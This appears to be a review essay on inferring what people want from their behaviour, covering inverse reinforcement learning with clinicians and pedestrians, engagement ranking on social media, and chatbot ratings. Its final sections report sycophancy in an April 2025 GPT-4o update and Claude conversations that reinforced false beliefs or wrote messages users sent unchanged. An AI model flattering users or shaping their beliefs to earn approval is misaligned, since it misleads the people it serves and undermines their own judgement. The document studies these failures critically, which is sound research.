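The patients then look identical to an IRL algorithm, but 75% of them get B and 25% get A. Under the noisy choice rule with β = 1, the algorithm infers that doctors value B more than A by log 3, or about 1.1, and that a quarter of their decisions are errors. Both conclusions are wrong, and a hospital that acted on them would give B to every patient who needs A.

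Recording blood pressure would help, because the doctors' choices would then be perfectly predictable, but data on more patients would only show the same proportions. Without blood pressure readings, our preferred explanation depends on whether we trust the data or the doctors more. Economists usually trust the decision-maker. Rawat and Rust explain that someone who chooses optimally will nearly always have a single best action, so economists attribute apparent randomness to information the person had and the analyst lacks.

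Benac and colleagues also assume that doctors choose well, and measure how much missing information it would take to make this true. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit an ordinary reward function to the recorded measurements and decisions.
2. Freeze that reward function, and give each patient's stay its own adjustments, which raise or lower the reward of each treatment when the patient's measurements are close to certain reference points.
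3. Find small adjustments that make the decisions look close to optimal, and average their total size over all the stays.

The adjustments add directly to the reward. If the algorithm could also set a weight that multiplied them, it could make every adjustment a thousand times smaller and the weight a thousand times larger without changing the reward, which would make the measure meaningless.

In the blood-pressure example, suppose the model has to give each doctor's choice a probability of 95%. The chosen treatment then needs a lead of log 19, or about 2.9. B already leads by 1.1, so patients who got B need an adjustment of about 1.8, and patients who got A need one of about 4.0. The average over all patients is 2.4. If the data included blood pressure, the ordinary reward function could predict every choice, and the adjustments would be close to zero.

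Benac and colleagues first tested the measure on simulated travellers whose routes depended on facts hidden from the algorithm. When one hidden fact determined one turn, the average adjustment was 1.2. When one fact determined two turns, it was 1.1, and when two separate facts determined the two turns, it was 2.7. The measure therefore rose with the amount of missing information, not with the number of puzzling decisions.

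They then applied it to a database of intensive-care stays. Every hour, clinicians treating low blood pressure could give a drug to raise it, fluids, both or neither. The researchers hid some of the recorded measurements from the algorithm to test the effect.

| What the algorithm saw | Decisions matched by the ordinary reward | Decisions matched after adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
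| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and uninformative measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Time and all 14 clinical measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

An algorithm disagreed with the clinicians in 45% of cases when given only the time and in 37% when given all the measurements. About 8 percentage points of the apparent error therefore came from withholding data that the clinicians had.

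The remaining 37% is harder to explain. Clinicians may have responded to something they saw at the bedside but did not record, or they may have had different habits or made mistakes. The adjustments cannot distinguish these possibilities, because each stay has 120 adjustable numbers (30 reference points times four possible actions), which can fit a doctor's habits as easily as a missing measurement. The rise to about 90% also measures fit rather than prediction, because the algorithm sets the adjustments after seeing the decisions.

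The assumption that doctors choose well is sometimes false. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. They know of no algorithm for automating medical judgements that accounts for fatigue, and the data usually omit how long the doctor had been working. They also cite a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues, which found that clinicians were more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. If an algorithm assumed these decisions were correct and looked for missing information to justify them, it would hide the bias.

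Shift times could help to separate the two explanations. If the puzzling decisions were concentrated in the last hours of a shift, and the patients seen then were similar to the others, fatigue would be a more likely explanation than a missing measurement.

### Pedestrians and drivers with limited foresight

A pedestrian who steps in front of a car may not mind the danger, or may not have looked far enough ahead to see it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using data from people in two simulators. In the first, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a road. They scored points for moving forward and finishing early, and lost points for collisions. In the second, 47 people drove on a three-lane highway and earned points more quickly at higher speeds, until they crashed, ran out of fuel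 or had overtaken every car.

Standard IRL assumes that people take the whole future into account. Kim and colleagues' method instead trains several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for drivers. Each planner uses a rough learned estimate for anything later. The method then infers how much weight to give each planner in each situation. In the fitted models, pedestrians looked less far ahead when a car was near, while drivers looked further.

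The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched what the person did, in episodes kept out of the training data.

| | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planner with limited foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several planners, with fixed weights in each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several planners, with weights that depend on the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
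| Imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly improved IRL's predictions. But imitation predicted people's actions better without inferring any motive, and on the highway a simple rule based on the time to a collision did as well as imitation. The gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the inferred motive is right.

The inferred motive changed very little. The rewards from the standard method and the new one had an average correlation of 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. By comparison, training the same method twice gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 for crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for overtaking. The better predictions must therefore have come mostly from a better account of how people planned.

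This is mildly reassuring. In simulations, ignoring a person's short-sightedness could lead a system to the wrong reward, but here an analyst who ignored it would have inferred roughly the same reward as one who allowed for it. However, the two methods learned from the same behaviour and share most of their assumptions, so they could easily make the same mistake. The correlations compare the two inferred rewards with each other, not with the simulators' scoring rules or what participants said they wanted. They also cover only situations that participants encountered.

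Both methods did avoid equating what people did with what they liked. The researchers divided the crossing task into ten kinds of situation, according to the pedestrian's position and the distance to the nearest car. Participants stood still more often than they walked forward in six of them, but the inferred rewards favoured walking forward in all ten. The methods had correctly treated waiting as a way to get across safely, rather than as something pedestrians enjoy.

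Kim and colleagues compared the inferred foresight with participants' questionnaire answers to test whether it reflected anything real about them. On the highway, more impulsive people showed larger changes in inferred foresight when a car was near (correlation 0.42 after adjusting for their score). The corresponding relationship for pedestrians was weaker and not statistically significant. The highway measure also varied a lot when the researchers retrained the model, so this is weak evidence.

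Kim and colleagues suggest testing the same person with and without time pressure. If people stepped in front of cars more often when they had less time to think, limited foresight would be a better explanation than indifference to danger. The test would have to keep the rewards the same, since someone with a bus to catch might knowingly accept more risk.

### Clicks and what people want to see

Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "inversion problem" for cases in which the goal depends on a mental state that the data do not measure, so someone has to infer it from behaviour. Their main example is a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner cannot resist Doritos, so they buy only a few small bags. The pantry detects that every bag gets eaten and starts ordering large ones. It predicts very well what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating more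 Doritos than they want to.

The pantry makes an error only because it is supposed to serve its owner. If its makers just wanted people to eat more, there would be no error. The same is true of news feeds that rank posts by how likely a user is to click, reply or linger. A company needs to know why people engage if it wants satisfied users, but not if it only wants engagement.

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a 2022 audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. The main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States and posts by friends of another religion lower in India, even after the researchers accounted for the user's interest in the content. When asked directly, users valued posts by friends from their own group and the other group about equally. Users may click on their own group's posts without thinking, or they may knowingly prefer their own group but not admit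 it in a survey.

Two findings support the first explanation. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, did not show the same pattern. If people had a settled preference for their own group, we would expect it to affect their choice of friends too. In a laboratory version of a recommender system, bias seemed to increase when people had to choose quickly.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether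 they wanted to see tweets like it.

The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows many angry accounts will see many angry tweets whatever the algorithm does. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the engagement ranking differed from the most recent tweets.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
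| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people wanted to see the algorithm's choices slightly more than the most recent tweets, so engagement was a weak but useful guide to what they wanted. It was misleading for political tweets, where people preferred the most recent ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform, which would look like approval to anyone who measured only behaviour.

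Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but most of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents. It contained less hostility than Twitter's feed towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so the result might have been different if more civil posts from opponents had been available.

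Stated wishes can mislead a system. People may give the answer they think the researcher wants, or claim to want serious news that they would never read. Someone may enjoy a hostile joke about their opponents but say they don't want to see more jokes like it. Even a sincere answer may describe a wish that the person would reject after thinking about its effects, such as never hearing from the other side. The survey shows that clicks and stated wishes differ, but it cannot show which is closer to what a person would want on reflection.

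The results also suggest that people's political preferences differ from the biases in the Facebook audit. Relying on what people said they wanted reduced the advantage of their own racial or religious group on Facebook, but increased the share of posts from their own political side on Twitter. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour political allies partly by deliberate choice and not just as a quick reaction.

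Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, describe a related dilemma. Respecting people's choices does little about their mistakes, but steering everyone towards the same option ignores their differences. They propose that algorithms act as "thought partners" that help people work out their own views. Such an algorithm would have to avoid changing people's goals, because it could otherwise create the preferences it was supposed to discover.

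### Replies that look like approval

Different actions by the same user can also point to different motives. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in late 2024. They asked each user which basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, mattered to them, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts.

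Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the user's values. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and −0.20 and +0.04 in a replication, so the mismatch is much clearer for Democrats.

One possible cause is that people reply to posts they disagree with. Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but for replies the correlation was −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Code that Twitter published in 2023 indicates that the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a 1% chance of a reply adds more to a post's score than a 25% chance of a like. A user who argues with a post may therefore get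 more posts of the same kind and argue with those too.

This complicates one of Kleinberg and colleagues' suggestions, which is to compare quick actions, such as clicking, with more deliberate ones, such as reading a whole article or commenting on it. This could help with the Doritos problem. But people can also write a comment or reply to express disagreement. Although writing a reply takes more thought than clicking "like", the replies in this study were a worse guide to people's values.

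The evidence about replies is limited. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and only about 7% were replies. They did not change how the algorithm treated replies, so they could not show that replies caused the mismatch. An experiment that reduced the weight on replies for some users could test directly whether they did.

Some motives are easier to separate. People often click on the first search result because it is first, even when a lower one would serve them better. Kleinberg and colleagues describe how researchers measured this effect by tracking people's eye movements, then built ranking algorithms that allowed for it. The researchers only had to identify one wrong reason for a click and estimate its effect, without fully explaining what searchers wanted.

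For news feeds, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a small number of users and using their answers to interpret everyone else's clicks. By analogy, if a survey found that 50-year-olds regretted eating Doritos and young athletes did not, a smart pantry could treat the two groups differently without asking every owner. This saves money, but any error in the survey answers would also distort how the system interprets everyone else's behaviour.

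### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, which are more explicit signals than clicks. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and started to withdraw it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

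In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

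An example shows how adding a signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from user ratings scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If ratings have a weight of 20%, the honest answer is ahead by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If they have a weight of 40%, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.2. Training then pushes the chatbot towards flattery, even though users' preferences haven't changed.

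OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. The user trial was a poor check on the thumbs-up signal. If people rate flattering answers highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that measures whether users like it.

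OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is the company's early assessment of its own mistake. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode is therefore good evidence that user approval can hide a serious problem, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up data caused it.

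A test can catch this kind of error if it measures the real goal separately. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind Meta's social chatbots, whose stated goal was to increase engagement. For version 12, a reward model trained on user traffic predicted a win rate above 70%, but engagement fell when real users tried it. The new version used far more emoji, so the researchers changed their data and instructions to reduce them. They noticed the failure because the trial measured engagement, which was their goal. OpenAI wanted answers that helped people, and a week of positive ratings cannot confirm that the answers helped.

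### What a thumbs-up means

Later evidence from another company suggests that the problem with ratings extends beyond GPT-4o. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would lead the user to form false beliefs, make judgements that did not reflect their own values, or act against those values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions about when to send them, and users appeared to send them unchanged.

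Severe cases were rare. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe type, a risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average in all subject areas.

A reward model trained on those ratings could therefore learn to favour answers that carry this risk. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". If a user gave a thumbs-up before regretting the message, that rating would still count in the answer's favour.

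Sharma and colleagues' comparison does not show that the risky part of a conversation caused its rating. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, which may also have contained useful advice, and people chose which conversations to rate. We also do not know how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings may reflect a real wish to let someone else decide, and they do not regard deferring to others as harmful in itself.

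Less explicit feedback is even harder to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which examined two large collections of chatbot conversations, found that users' later messages often contained negative feedback and rarely contained praise. A reply within ten minutes, which Nie and colleagues treated as a sign that the user had found the chatbot's answer engaging, may therefore be a complaint or a correction. Praise can mislead too, because the prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Some users may have been pleased that the chatbot did something its developers did not want.

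Some people also have good reasons to want an agreeable chatbot. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) reports on LGBTQ+ people who use chatbots for advice about health and relationships. Several valued having their feelings validated, often because they had no comparable support from other people. One transgender participant said that looking for affirmation elsewhere could be slow and disheartening, and could expose them to transphobia. Another participant, who disliked AI, worried that a chatbot that only tells people what they want to hear would never question their behaviour. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users described benefits to their mental health, while others lost confidence in their work when they realised the praise had been flattery.

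Suppose two people show a chatbot a short story and give its enthusiastic answer a thumbs-up. One wanted encouragement after a bad week, and the other wanted to know whether the story was ready to send to a publisher. Their ratings are identical, but only the first person got what they wanted. Asking them at the time what kind of response they wanted would reveal their different motives, and so would asking the second person again after the publisher replied.
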